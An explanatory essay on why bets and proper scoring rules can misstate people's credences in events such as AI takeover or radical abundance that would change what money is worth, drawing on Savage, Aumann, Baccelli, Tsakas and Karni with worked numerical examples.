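# Eliciting beliefs about events that would change what money is worth

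## How a bet reveals a belief, and how the worth of money distorts it

Belief elicitation is the practice of finding out how probable a person thinks something is. Since Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti set out the idea in works published in the 1930s, economists and philosophers have mostly done this by offering people bets and inferring their beliefs from their choices. They could simply ask, but a choice with money on it is supposed to show the belief on which a person is ready to act, as *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) explains.

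Bets reveal beliefs less reliably when the event would change what money is worth. Two such events often come up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). One is takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity, with or without human extinction. The other is radical abundance, in which AI makes people so rich that an extra dollar matters much less to them, or matters in some different way. People disagree widely about how probable these outcomes are, but their bets may not show what they really think. Anyone who wins a bet on takeover collects the winnings in a world where money may be close to useless, so the price they will pay for the bet depends on both how probable they think takeover is and how much they expect money to be worth afterward.

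### A bet on rain

A person's credence in something is how probable they think it is, as a number from 0 to 1. A state is one of the ways the world may turn out, such as rain or no rain. Utility is how much an outcome is worth to a person, which may differ from how many dollars it brings.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, uses a contract that pays one unit of money, say a dollar, if it rains at noon tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. Suppose that Ann's credence in rain is 0.3, so she expects the contract to pay 30 cents on average. If dollars are all she cares about, she will buy it for anything less than 30 cents, sell it for anything more, and be indifferent at exactly 30 cents. The price at which she is indifferent is her betting price, q, which here equals her credence, p. Schwarz compares this procedure to weighing the contract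 against its price on a scale, with the dollar as the standard kilogram.

In practice people may haggle or bluff about a price. Researchers therefore often use a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which a person who cares only about expected money does best by reporting their true credence. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the most common example, the quadratic rule. An investor asks an analyst for the probability r that a project will succeed, and pays

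100 × [1 − (1 − r)²] if it succeeds, and 100 × [1 − r²] if it fails.

An analyst who truthfully reports a credence of 0.75 gets 93.75 after a success and 43.75 after a failure, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 0.5 would pay 75 either way. For any credence p, the average payment increases as the report r rises towards p and decreases as r rises beyond it, because the slope is 200 × (p − r).

Reporting a probability under a proper scoring rule is equivalent to betting. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, set out the general form of all proper rules for yes-or-no questions. Under any of these rules, raising the report slightly from r increases the payment if the event happens in proportion to 1 − r, and reduces the payment if it does not in proportion to r. Someone who buys a few more rain contracts at a price of r gains and loses in the same proportions. The person keeps raising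 the report until the price is no longer attractive, so the report ends up at the betting price. Whatever distorts the betting price therefore distorts the report equally.

### When the event changes what a dollar is worth

Rain doesn't change what a dollar is worth to Ann. Now suppose the contract pays on an event that would make an extra dollar worth w times as much to her as in the ordinary state, where w is the relative worth of money. If w is 0.1, a dollar after the event is worth as much to her as ten cents in ordinary times. Economists call this state-dependent utility, meaning that the same prize is worth more to a person in one state than in another.

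Take a contract small enough that winning or losing it would not itself alter how much further dollars matter to her. If the event happens she gains 1 − q dollars, each worth w. If it does not, she loses q dollars, each worth 1. She is indifferent when the expected gain matches the expected loss:

p × w × (1 − q) = (1 − p) × q

Solving for q gives the price formula:

q = pw / (pw + 1 − p)

In terms of odds, the same result is q / (1 − q) = w × p / (1 − p), so her betting odds are her real odds multiplied by w. When w is 1, the price equals her credence, as it did with the rain.

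If Ann's credence in takeover is 20% and w is 0.1, her price is 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4 cents. Anyone who read that price as a probability would conclude that she thinks takeover is very unlikely. If w is 0, the numerator is zero, and so is the price, whether her credence is 1% or 99%.

An observer usually has the opposite task, of starting from a price and wanting the credence. Turned round, the formula reads

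p = q / (q + w × (1 − q))

and it needs a value for w, which the price does not supply. The table gives the credences that fit a betting price of 5 cents. For comparison, the last column gives the price at which someone with a fixed credence of 20% would be indifferent.

| Relative worth of money, w | Credence that fits a price of 5 cents | Price that fits a credence of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 71 cents |
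| 2 | 2.6% | 33 cents |
| 1 | 5% | 20 cents |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 11 cents |
| 0.1 | 34% | 2.4 cents |
| 0.01 | 84% | 0.25 cents |

A person who will pay at most 5 cents for a bet on takeover may think it very unlikely or may be fairly sure it will happen. More bets of the same kind would not show which is true, for reasons that apply generally.

This problem is not specific to AI. In *Belief identification by proxy*, the economist Elias Tsakas (2025) describes a woman whose husband is paralysed with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease from which he may recover. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs 10,000 dollars and pays 100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, her credence in his recovery is 90%. But extra money would mean more to her if he were well enough to enjoy it with her. If a dollar is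 worth 81 times as much to her in that case, the same indifference implies a credence of only 10%. A ratio of 81 is hard to believe for a household, but it is not obviously extreme for an AI takeover.

Tsakas also applies the quadratic scoring rule to the same woman and finds that, even though she is indifferent to risk, her reported odds differ from her real odds by a factor equal to the ratio of the two worths of money, as in the price formula. He notes that applied work using such rules assumes that people have no stake in the events they forecast. Ramsey called events that meet this condition "ethically neutral".

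When w = 0, a person's bets hide her belief entirely. Baccelli imagines a political expert who is convinced that a certain candidate will win, and who thinks that result such a disaster that no sum of money would matter to her afterwards. She will stake nothing on the candidate, just like someone who thinks the candidate has no chance. Decision theorists call an event on which a person will stake nothing a null event, so the term covers both events she thinks impossible and events after which no prize would matter to her.

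### Extinction, survival and abundance

"Takeover" and "abundance" cover several quite different worlds, and w is unlikely to be the same in all of them. The formula extends easily. Give each state its own credence and its own worth of money, and multiply the two. The betting price of a contract is then the sum of these products over the states in which the contract pays, divided by their sum over all states:

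q = (sum of p × w over the states where the contract pays) / (sum of p × w over all states)

The argument is the same as before. The buyer gains 1 − q in the states where the bet pays and loses q in the others. People in finance have long used such prices, which they call, somewhat misleadingly, risk-neutral probabilities. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| State | Credence | w | Credence × w | Price of a contract on this state |
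|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither takeover nor abundance | 60% | 1 | 0.60 | 92.3 cents |
| Abundance | 20% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 6.2 cents |
| Takeover with survivors | 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.5 cents |
| Extinction | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 cents |

This person thinks the two kinds of takeover together are as likely as abundance, but will pay four times as much for the abundance contract. The price for "neither" is well above the credence, even though money keeps its usual value in that state, because money is worth less in all the others. A contract on a coin toss would still be priced at 50 cents, because it would pay out half the time in every state.

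Extinction is the simplest case, since nobody would be left to collect on a contract that pays if it happens. Nobody would be left to pay either, so even someone who is 90% sure of extinction will gladly sell the contract for a cent. Believers and doubters will both sell at almost any price, so their willingness to sell tells us nothing about how likely they think extinction is.

The value of w is much less clear for a takeover with survivors. Money might lose all value, or its owners might lose their claim to it, and then w is again near zero. But some form of money might still buy food or safety when people need them badly, which would push w above 1. Baccelli gives a milder example of the partial case, in which a husband gives his wife an even chance of surviving an operation and would enjoy everything half as much without her. With p and w both at 0.5, his bets suggest that he puts the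 risk of her death at one in three.

If AI brings abundance, the winner of a bet can collect but is already rich, so the winnings may matter less. In the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli observed that a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man, and proposed that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth. On that assumption, the worth of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth, so someone whom AI made fifty times richer would have a w of 0.02. Other assumptions are possible. If goods became nearly free while land or influence stayed scarce, a dollar would matter for different purposes, and a person who missed out on the new wealth might want the winnings more than before.

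Armantier and Treich tested the effect of getting richer, on a very small scale, with 301 people, mostly university students, in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, in June 2009. Participants judged the probability of events in the roll of two ten-sided dice, such as the total falling within a certain range, and a quadratic rule paid them up to 4,000 CFA francs, about 9 dollars. Two groups would also receive a bonus if the event happened, 2,000 francs in one group and 8,000 in the other. The dice were the same for everyone, but both bonus groups reported significantly lower probabilities than the control group. The bonus made additional money matter a little less if the event happened, so participants shifted their reports to earn more if it didn't. The size of the shift did not match the theory exactly, and even the larger bonus was only about a fifth of a new graduate's monthly salary, so the result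 is better evidence for the direction of the distortion than for its size in a transformed world.

### Risk aversion, impatience and default

Three other things can pull a betting price away from a credence, and it is easy to mistake them for the effect of w.

Risk aversion is the best studied distortion. Liu and Saona's analyst, with a credence of 0.75, may prefer the certain 75 to a gamble that averages 81.25, and so report 0.5. This can happen even if money is worth the same whether or not the event occurs, because the analyst dislikes the spread between 93.75 and 43.75. Under the usual scoring rules, risk aversion pulls reports towards one half, so a cautious person with a credence of 20% reports something higher, whereas a w below 1 makes the same person report something lower. The effect of risk aversion also fades as the stakes shrink. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*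 (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) shows that the reported probability approaches the true one as the payments approach zero, provided that the person has no other stake in the event. This is not guaranteed when the person has such a stake, because if a dollar is worth a tenth as much after takeover, that ratio stays the same however small the bet.

Some experimenters deal with risk aversion by paying in lottery tickets, so that a better forecast gives a better chance of winning a fixed prize. Tsakas counts this among the methods that still give distorted beliefs, because the prize is worth more in one state than in another.

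The price of a bet also depends on when it pays, because people prefer to have money sooner. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky 100 dollars in return for 200 inflation-adjusted dollars in 2030 if the world had not ended by then. Writing on Econlib (2017), Caplan described this as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, because at that rate he could double his money by 2030 without betting. Even a contract that is certain to pay is cheap today if it pays years from now. Dividing the contract's price by the price of a safe bond that pays one dollar on the same date in every state corrects for this. If waiting halves the value of a dollar to Ann, then with her credence of 20% and a w of 0.1, she pays 1 cent for the takeover contract and 41 cents for the bond. The ratio is 2.4%, the same as before, so the correction removes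 the effect of impatience but not the effect of w.

The dates in a contract cause a further difficulty. The LessWrong post *You can't really bet on doom* describes someone who bets on collapse between 2028 and 2030 and is right that it will happen, but loses the money because it comes in 2032. A price on "takeover by 2030" can at best reveal a person's credence in takeover by 2030, which may be far below their credence in takeover at any time.

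Finally, the loser of a bet may default. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about a bet between Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn, one reader suggested that Grilo might have to worry about whether Colbourn would have the money in four years. If a buyer pays up front and thinks the seller has only a 50% chance of honouring the contract, her betting price halves, so Ann's falls from 2.4 cents to 1.2. A trusted third party who holds both stakes can remove this danger, which would return Ann's price to 2.4 cents. That is still far below 20 cents, because the third party cannot make the money useful to her after a takeover.

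## The case that bets alone cannot reveal these beliefs

Ann will pay about 2.4 cents for the takeover contract because her credence in takeover is 20% and she expects a dollar to keep a tenth of its worth if it happens. Ben would pay the same with a credence of 2.4%, because he expects a dollar to keep all of its worth. So would Cara, whose credence is 50% and who expects a dollar to keep a fortieth of its worth. Further bets, at other odds or for larger sums, would not reveal which belief lies behind the price, because Ann, Ben and Cara agree about every bet on takeover that anyone could offer them.

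### The rescaling argument

Suppose the world has n possible states. A person gives state i a credence of pᵢ, and uᵢ stands for the utility of whatever a bet pays her in that state. She chooses the bet with the highest expected utility:

V = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

For each state i, we can pick any positive number aᵢ, multiply the credence in that state by aᵢ, and divide the utility by aᵢ. Every product in the sum stays the same, since (aᵢpᵢ) × (uᵢ/aᵢ) = pᵢuᵢ. The new credences may not add up to 1, so we divide each by their total, K. The sum then becomes V/K. K is positive and the same for every bet, so the bets stay in the same order. A person with the new credences and utilities therefore makes the same choices as the original person.

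Ann's credences and utilities become Ben's when the multipliers are 0.1 for takeover and 1 for everything else. Multiplying her credences of 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.02 and 0.8, and dividing these by their total, 0.82, gives 2.4% and 97.6%. Her utility for a dollar after takeover was 0.1, and dividing it by the multiplier of 0.1 gives 1. Other multipliers would give Cara's credences and utilities, or any other credence in takeover except 0 or 1.

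The table shows two bets that test this. Each person loses 1 dollar if there is no takeover and wins 50 or 30 dollars, depending on the bet, if there is one. The last two columns give the expected gain, valued in ordinary dollars.

| Person | Credence in takeover | w | Winning 50 dollars | Winning 30 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% | 0.1 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Ben | 2.4% | 1 | +0.24 | −0.24 |
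| Cara | 50% | 0.025 | +0.13 | −0.13 |

All three accept the 50-dollar bet, refuse the 30-dollar one and change their minds at 40 dollars. Larger stakes would not separate them, because the rescaling in the argument applies to the whole utility function in each state, however curved it is. Offering a new bet after some piece of news would not separate them either. If all three agree that the news multiplies the odds of takeover by four, Ann's credence rises to 50%, Ben's to 9.1% and Cara's to 80%, yet each of them will now pay 9.1 cents. As Tsakas points out, even a complete record of a person's preferences among bets would not determine her credences.

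Ramsey hoped to start from an event that a person treats as an even chance. Suppose that, for any two prizes x and y, someone is indifferent between "x if the event happens and y if it doesn't" and the reverse. Her choices fit a credence of one half, but Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that they fit a credence of one third just as well if money is worth twice as much to her when the event happens. Nobody would take that possibility seriously for a coin toss, because everyone already knows that money is worth the same after heads as after tails, but we can't learn that from her choices.

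The multipliers must be positive, so rescaling never turns a positive credence into zero. Baccelli concludes that bets by themselves establish only that someone willing to bet on an event at all thinks it possible. They do not show which of two possible events that person thinks more likely.

### Aumann's letter to Savage

Economists' standard method for inferring beliefs comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain postulates chooses as if she had a utility function and a unique probability for each event. But the probabilities are unique only if we assume that her utility function is the same in every state.

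The game theorist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage about this in January 1971, giving the example of a man whose gravely ill wife must have an operation that will either cure or kill her. Savage thought that a better description of the prizes would remove the difficulty, though this reply has its own problems. He also admitted that the problem was serious and wrote, in words that Tsakas quotes, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along". The economist Jacques Drèze published the correspondence in a 1987 collection of essays, which includes Aumann's side as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*.

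### Four husbands

Baccelli calls the man in this example Mr. Smith and imagines four ways he might react to his wife's death. Mr. Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so his wife wants his honest opinion of her chances before she agrees to the operation. A decision theorist offers him bets of up to 100 dollars on the outcome. In all four versions, x dollars are worth x to him if she survives, but the versions differ in what the money is worth to him if she dies.

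| Husband | True credence in her death | Worth of x dollars if she dies | Postulate broken | Result of Savage's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1/2 | √x | Fourth | No consistent ranking of events |
| Ascetic | 1/3 | −x | Third | Her death ranks below an impossible event |
| Devastated | 1/2 | The same for every x | None | Credence in her death of 0 |
| Downhearted | 1/2 | x/2 | None | Credence in her death of 1/3 |

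The cautious husband would become averse to risk if his wife died. Suppose he can bet either on her death, which has a probability of 50%, or on her surviving and a card drawn at random from five being the ace, which has a probability of 10%. A prize of 100 dollars would be worth 100 to him if she lived but only 10 if she died. The bet on the ace is then worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the bet on her death 0.5 × 10 = 5, so he bets on the ace. A prize of 9 dollars would be worth 9 if she lived and 3 if she died, so the bets are worth 0.9 and 1.5, and he bets on her death. This violates Savage's fourth postulate, which requires that the size of the prize not affect which event a person prefers to bet on. Baccelli points out that the husband is not irrational. The postulate excludes people whose attitude to risk depends on the state of the world. Savage's method works for any attitude to risk that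 is the same in every state, whereas de Finetti's earlier method worked only for people who were indifferent to risk.

If his wife died, the ascetic husband would give up worldly things and would rather not have the money. This breaks the third postulate, under which someone who prefers more money to less must also prefer more money given any event that matters to their choices. Given a choice between a dollar if his wife dies and a dollar if something impossible happens, he takes the second bet, because it never gives him a dollar he doesn't want. If we took that choice as evidence of his beliefs, we would conclude that he thinks the impossible event is more likely than her death.

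An observer would notice something wrong with both of these husbands. The observer would also notice something wrong with a person who expected rich people to be the first targets after a takeover, because she would refuse money payable in that event even as a gift.

The devastated husband and the downhearted husband are harder to deal with, because they obey every postulate and their bets look normal. The devastated husband, like the political expert who dreads one candidate, will bet nothing on the event, so Savage's method gives his wife's death a probability of zero, although he thinks it as likely as not. Extinction raises the same problem, because every prize has the same utility to a person in a state where she does not exist.

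Bets can still reveal something about the outcomes other than extinction. Suppose someone gives extinction a 40% chance, abundance 12% and neither 48%, and suppose for simplicity that money would be worth the same in the last two cases. She will price a $1 contract on abundance at 20 cents and one on "neither" at 80 cents, just as someone would who thinks extinction impossible and abundance 20% likely. Her bets show that she thinks "neither" is four times as likely as abundance, but they don't show how likely she thinks extinction is.

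The downhearted husband, who would enjoy everything half as much, illustrates a partial loss in the worth of money, such as the survivors of a takeover might face. His choices pass every consistency test because Savage's postulates restrict only the shape of the utility function, and halving every utility does not change that shape. He still prefers more money to less and takes the same view of risk. So checking Ann's bets for consistency would not show whether she resembles him. Baccelli describes the assumption that money is worth the same in every state as "a metaphysical commitment of sorts", because no observation of choices could count against it in such a case.

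Abundance is a mixture of these cases. On Bernoulli's logarithmic assumption, the person whom AI made fifty times richer, with her w of 0.02, would look like the downhearted husband when the bets were small and more like the cautious husband when they were very large. Suppose her credence in abundance is 20%, and she can bet either on abundance or on a lottery draw that has a 0.5% chance of coming up in a world without abundance. For a small prize she would rather bet on the draw, since 0.2 × 0.02 is less than 0.005. For a prize as large as her present wealth she would rather bet on abundance. That prize is worth 0.69 to her in the ordinary world and 0.02 in the abundant one, so her expected gain in utility is 0.0035 from the draw and 0.0040 from abundance. An observer could notice the reversal, but would learn only that her utility depends on the state. The rescaling argument would still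 apply, so her credence would remain unknown.

Other versions of Savage's theorem have the same problem. In the popular version that Aumann and Frank Anscombe published in 1963, the prizes are lotteries with known odds. According to *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, the probabilities derived from it may not match a person's beliefs, even when her preferences look the same in every state.

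### One trader, two currencies

The problem can arise without a catastrophe, as in a 1990 example by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane that needs only two currencies. Suppose that tomorrow a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen. A trader, Dana, deals in small contracts on the rate, and both the price and the prize are paid tomorrow, once everyone knows the rate.

She is indifferent between a third of a dollar and a contract that pays 1 dollar if the rate is 100, and the same is true of the contracts for 125 and 150. If a dollar is worth the same to her at every rate, her credence in each rate is 1/3.

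Suppose she is now offered contracts in yen. A contract that pays 100 yen if the rate is 100 gives her a one-third chance of 1 dollar, or 0.3333 dollars on average. Each yen she pays is worth 0.01, 0.008 or 0.00667 dollars, depending on the rate, and 0.00822 on average. She is therefore indifferent to buying the contract at a price of 0.3333 / 0.00822 = 40.54 yen. The same calculation gives 32.43 yen for a contract on a rate of 125 and 27.03 for one on 150.

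| Yen per dollar tomorrow | Credence from her dollar bets | Credence from her yen bets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3333 | 0.4054 |
| 125 | 0.3333 | 0.3243 |
| 150 | 0.3333 | 0.2703 |

Dana has not changed her mind between the two sets of bets. She obeys Savage's postulates in both currencies, and in each there is a utility function that stays the same whatever the exchange rate turns out to be. At most one of the two readings can be correct, because the dollar and the yen cannot both keep their worth when the rate moves. If Dana lives in Ohio and buys everything in dollars, the dollar reading is the sensible one, but an observer has to learn that from how she lives, because her bets are the same under either reading.

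The choice of currency could matter far more for a bet on a takeover. Suppose Ann's credence in a takeover is 20%, and she expects that after one, a dollar would be worth a tenth as much to her and a sack of rice five times as much. The price formula then gives 2.4% if she bets in dollars and 56% if she bets in rice.

### Scoring rules and lottery tickets

Reporting a number under a scoring rule amounts to betting, so the rescaling argument applies to it too. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, extends the point to almost all methods designed to elicit honest answers, because in each one a person picks one bet from a menu.

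Paying in lottery tickets is the most instructive failure, since it does solve the problem of risk aversion. The experimenter fixes one prize, say 100 dollars, and under the quadratic version someone who reports r wins it with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. She can only win the prize or not win it, so the curvature of her utility function no longer matters. What does matter is how much winning is worth to her in each state. Let that be U₁ if the event happens and U₀ if it does not. Her expected utility from the report is

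p × U₁ × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × U₀ × [1 − r²]

The slope with respect to r is 2pU₁(1 − r) − 2(1 − p)U₀r, and setting it to zero gives

r / (1 − r) = (U₁ / U₀) × p / (1 − p)

This is the price formula with U₁/U₀ in place of w. When winning is worth the same in both states, the ratio is 1 and Ann reports her credence, however much she dislikes risk. If her credence is 20% and the prize is worth a tenth as much to her after takeover, her best report is 2.4%. If the prize is worth 1 in the ordinary state, reporting 20% has an expected utility of 0.775, and reporting 2.4% has an expected utility of 0.800. If she thinks that takeover means extinction, U₁ is zero and her best report is zero, whatever she believes about the chance of takeover.

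Another popular method is to find Ann's matching probability. She chooses between winning the prize if takeover happens and winning it with a known chance k, and the matching probability is the k at which she is indifferent. The lottery can pay whether or not takeover happens, so it is worth k × (pU₁ + (1 − p)U₀) to her, while the bet on takeover is worth pU₁. Setting the two equal gives a k of 2.4%. Some experimenters instead run a clock auction, raising k until she switches from the bet to the lottery, and she switches at the same k.

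These methods are still widely used because they are simple, and in many experiments the assumption behind them does no harm. Tsakas thinks it may do harm in surveys about elections. Democrats and Republicans give very different probabilities for the same result, and researchers usually conclude that the two groups have different beliefs. But respondents may also be exaggerating their own side's chances because they care who wins. The same doubt applies to forecasts about AI, since the people who make them often care a great deal about the outcome.

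### "Every version predicts the same bets"

One reply is that this problem doesn't matter. If Ann, Ben and Cara accept and refuse the same bets, a theory that treats all three as Ben, the simplest case, predicts everything they will do. Early decision theorists had a similar attitude. According to Tsakas, they wanted to predict choices and give subjective probability a firm foundation, not to find out what anyone actually believed. Assuming that utility was the same in every state served both purposes. Applied economists who later did want to know people's beliefs adopted the same probabilities and treated them as those beliefs.

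Some theorists go further and stop separating beliefs from utilities altogether. They assign each prize in each state a single value, which combines how likely the state is with how much the prize would be worth in it. These values are all a bookmaker needs to know what Ann will pay. A philosophical version of the reply holds that beliefs have meaning only as part of a model that separates them from utilities, so it makes no sense to ask for Ann's real credence outside the model. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes this view as compatible with its results but does not endorse it.

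Most people who ask Ann about takeover want to use her opinion, not sell her a contract. Mrs. Smith, for example, is deciding whether to have the operation. If her husband is the downhearted one, his bets will put her chances at two in three when he thinks they are even. Baccelli accepts that such bets accurately predict the husband's own choices, apart from some strategic settings that unfold over time, but says this is beside the point when the aim is to identify beliefs. A government official who takes Ann's 2.4 cents as an expert forecast has the same problem as Mrs. Smith. The official needs Ann's estimate of the risk, not the value she puts on money, and will plan for a risk of one in forty when she thinks it is one in five.

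### Redescribing the prize

Savage's own answer was to redescribe what Mr. Smith can win. Instead of a prize of 50 dollars, there are two different prizes, "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded" and "50 dollars and the operation has failed", which can have different utilities. The utility of each full description is then constant by definition. For Ann, "a dollar after takeover" and "a dollar as usual" would likewise be different prizes, and it would not be odd for her to care less for one of them.

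This describes Mr. Smith reasonably well, but it does not help to find his credence. Savage's method compares events by attaching the same prize to each in turn. Baccelli notes that under the new description the method would need options that give a prize such as "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded" in every state, including those in which it has failed. Nobody can offer such an option, and it is hard to see what preferring it would mean. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* considers three ways of dealing with these incoherent options and finds that each limits what choice experiments can reveal about beliefs.

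If the observer keeps only the options that someone could offer, those options are the old bets with longer names. "50 dollars and takeover has happened" can still be paid only if takeover has happened. Ann ranks the options and the multipliers work on them just as before. Baccelli also objects that the new description makes it impossible to say that money might be worth more in one state than in another, which insurance economists routinely assume when they study health.

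A more practical version of the reply is to bet in a prize whose worth stays the same whether or not the event happens. This would work if anyone could find such a prize. But Dana's bets in dollars and in yen look equally coherent, so her choices cannot show which currency has constant worth, and we need other grounds to decide. For extinction, no such prize exists.

### Are choices the only evidence?

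Much of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence. Economists have traditionally followed the doctrine of revealed preference, which holds that any unobservable psychological notion, such as belief, must correspond to some pattern in observable choices. The doctrine has a sensible motive, since people can say things without consequence and may boast or cheer for their side.

On a strict reading of the doctrine, though, nobody could conclude from Ann's price that her credence is 2.4%, because that conclusion assumes money is worth the same to her in every state. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes in the 2019 paper, calls this assumption a convention that "lacks choice-behavioral implications". Choices alone reveal only the product of credence and worth. A researcher who reports a credence has relied on something else, if only a judgement that the event is too minor to affect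 what money is worth to anyone. That judgement is reasonable for rain but not for takeover.

Theorists who accept that bets alone cannot reveal these beliefs have responded in different ways. Robert Nau holds that a person's true probability makes sense only as a basic notion, "revealed by unsubstantiated verbal reports". Drèze wanted to rely on choices and looked for situations in which a person can influence the event, because what she does to bring it about or prevent it gives information that her bets do not. Drèze and Rustichini, in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, agree that observable choices do not identify probabilities when the person has no such influence. Baccelli concluded in 2015 that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond actual choices, such as preferences about hypothetical situations.

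The rescaling argument assumes that a person adds up credence times utility over the states. Some people may follow other rules, for instance because they weigh up a range of probabilities instead of having a single one in mind. Baccelli (2019) argues that under certain assumptions such people are less exposed to the problem, and that their choices can reveal their beliefs even if they have no influence over the event. Baccelli warns against taking this as good news for the doctrine of revealed preference, and it doesn't help an observer whose subject follows the standard rule, as Ann does. Drèze's approach is little help in her case either, because she has almost no influence over an AI takeover, just as Mr. Smith has almost none over his wife's operation.

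## The case that richer choices can separate belief from the worth of money

Anyone who knows w can convert Ann's price of 2.4 cents into her credence. Bets on takeover cannot reveal w, but other choices might, and decision theorists have proposed several kinds since the 1960s. Each kind requires data that a bookmaker would never collect and relies on an assumption that choices cannot fully test. Some of these assumptions are much easier to accept for a sick husband or a loan applicant than for an AI takeover.

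### Choosing under imagined odds

The most direct approach is to tell Ann what probability to assume. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, combined a person's actual preferences with the preferences she would have if the states had stipulated probabilities. Suppose a researcher asks Ann to imagine that the chance of takeover is 50%, then asks what sum, paid only if there is no takeover, would be as good as 100 dollars paid only if there is one. Ann says 10 dollars, because a dollar after takeover is worth a tenth as much to her. Her own credence doesn't affect her answer, since the researcher has replaced it with 50%. So w is 0.1, and her 2.4 cents imply a credence of 20%. Ben would say 100 dollars and Cara 2.50, which imply credences of 2.4% and 50%.

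This takes only one question besides the ordinary bets. It assumes that Ann is consistent, meaning that a dollar after takeover matters as much to her when she imagines the odds as when she bets at her own. *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility* (Wakker 1987) adapted the result from lotteries over prizes to other kinds of outcome, including amounts of money.

But the choice of 50% was arbitrary. If Ann's answers imply a w of 0.1 when she imagines a 50% chance of takeover and 0.05 when she imagines a 10% chance, her credence comes out as 20% in the first case and 33% in the second. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* finds that the 1983 method does not guarantee a unique credence, because it depends on an arbitrary probability like this one.

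A fuller method, which Karni and Schmeidler first set out in 1981, does guarantee one. It asks for preferences among lotteries whose prizes specify both the state and the money. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, who devised Dana's currency example, also let a person compare lotteries in different states. Suppose one lottery gives Ann an even chance of "takeover, and 1,000 extra dollars" or "no takeover, and nothing extra", and another gives her an even chance of "takeover, and nothing extra" or "no takeover, and 100 extra dollars". She is indifferent between them, which again shows that w is 0.1. These options avoid the contradiction in Savage's redescribed prizes because the lottery itself determines whether the takeover happens.

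The two lotteries must make takeover equally likely, or Ann's dislike of takeover will outweigh the prizes in her choice. If takeover itself is as bad for her as losing 100,000 dollars, a lottery that makes it one percentage point more likely has to offer her about 1,000 dollars more in expected worth to make up for it.

Baccelli notes that imagined odds also separate the two kinds of null event. When asked to imagine that takeover has a 50% chance, someone who had thought it impossible begins to care about prizes that would pay out after it. Someone who expects takeover to make money worthless still does not care about them, though this does not reveal her credence in takeover.

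Nobody can actually carry out these options. If the stipulated probability equals Ann's real credence, her answer describes an ordinary choice. Otherwise it describes what she would choose if she believed something she doesn't, and no researcher can pay her according to it. The method therefore replaces an unpaid statement about belief with an unpaid statement about the worth of money. That may still be an improvement when someone has a reason to exaggerate the chance of takeover and no reason to misdescribe what money would do for her afterwards. But a person who understood how the researcher would use her answer could distort it just as easily.

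### Very large stakes and hidden wealth

In the 1990s Edi Karni tried to do without imagined beliefs by using very large stakes. Karni's *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (1999) describes an experiment for people whose utility depends on the state. Jaffray and Karni's *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (1999) develops a similar procedure for people whose existing wealth the researcher cannot see. Both papers assume that utility is bounded, so no fortune can raise it above some ceiling. If no debt can push it below some floor either, an enormous win brings a person close to the ceiling and an enormous loss close to the floor, whatever she had to begin with, so differences in wealth between states stop mattering.

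An invented example shows how large the stakes must be. Suppose Ann thinks abundance has a 20% chance of coming. She has 100,000 dollars now and would have 5 million if it came. Her utility is W / (1 + |W|), where W is her total wealth in units of 100,000 dollars, so her utility always lies between −1 and 1. She chooses between two bets, each of which wins or loses the same sum. She wins the first if abundance comes, and she wins the second with a known probability k. The table shows the k at which she is indifferent between them.

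| Sum won or lost | Known chance that Ann treats as equal to abundance |
|---|---|
| 10,000 dollars | 0.04% |
| 1 million dollars | 0.11% |
| 10 million dollars | 19.9% |

The last figure is almost exactly her credence, but a person with 100,000 dollars cannot pay a debt of 10 million, and few researchers could pay the prize. Tsakas points out that the approach requires either extreme expense or hypothetical stakes, and Karni acknowledged this at the time.

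It also needs the ceiling and the floor to be equally far apart in every state. That is reasonable if abundance only makes Ann richer, and even if everything costs ten times as much after a takeover, since a large enough fortune would overcome the higher prices. But if survivors could not buy freedom or safety at any price, the whole range from ruin to unlimited wealth might matter a tenth as much to Ann after takeover. Her answer would then approach 2.4% as the stakes grew, as it does when they are small.

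Jaffray and Karni's other procedure uses a person's choices to work out her hidden wealth before eliciting her beliefs. This suits someone who holds shares in an AI company and would be much richer if abundance came. Suppose Ann's utility is the logarithm of her wealth, and she can choose between $1 million for certain and a known chance of $2 million, both paid only if abundance comes. She will be indifferent at a chance of 54% if she would already have $5 million in abundance, and at 79% if she would have only $100,000. Her credence in abundance doesn't affect her choice, because neither option pays anything without it. If she is indifferent at 54%, we can infer that she would have $5 million in abundance, fifty times her present $100,000, so w is 0.02 and her betting price can be corrected.

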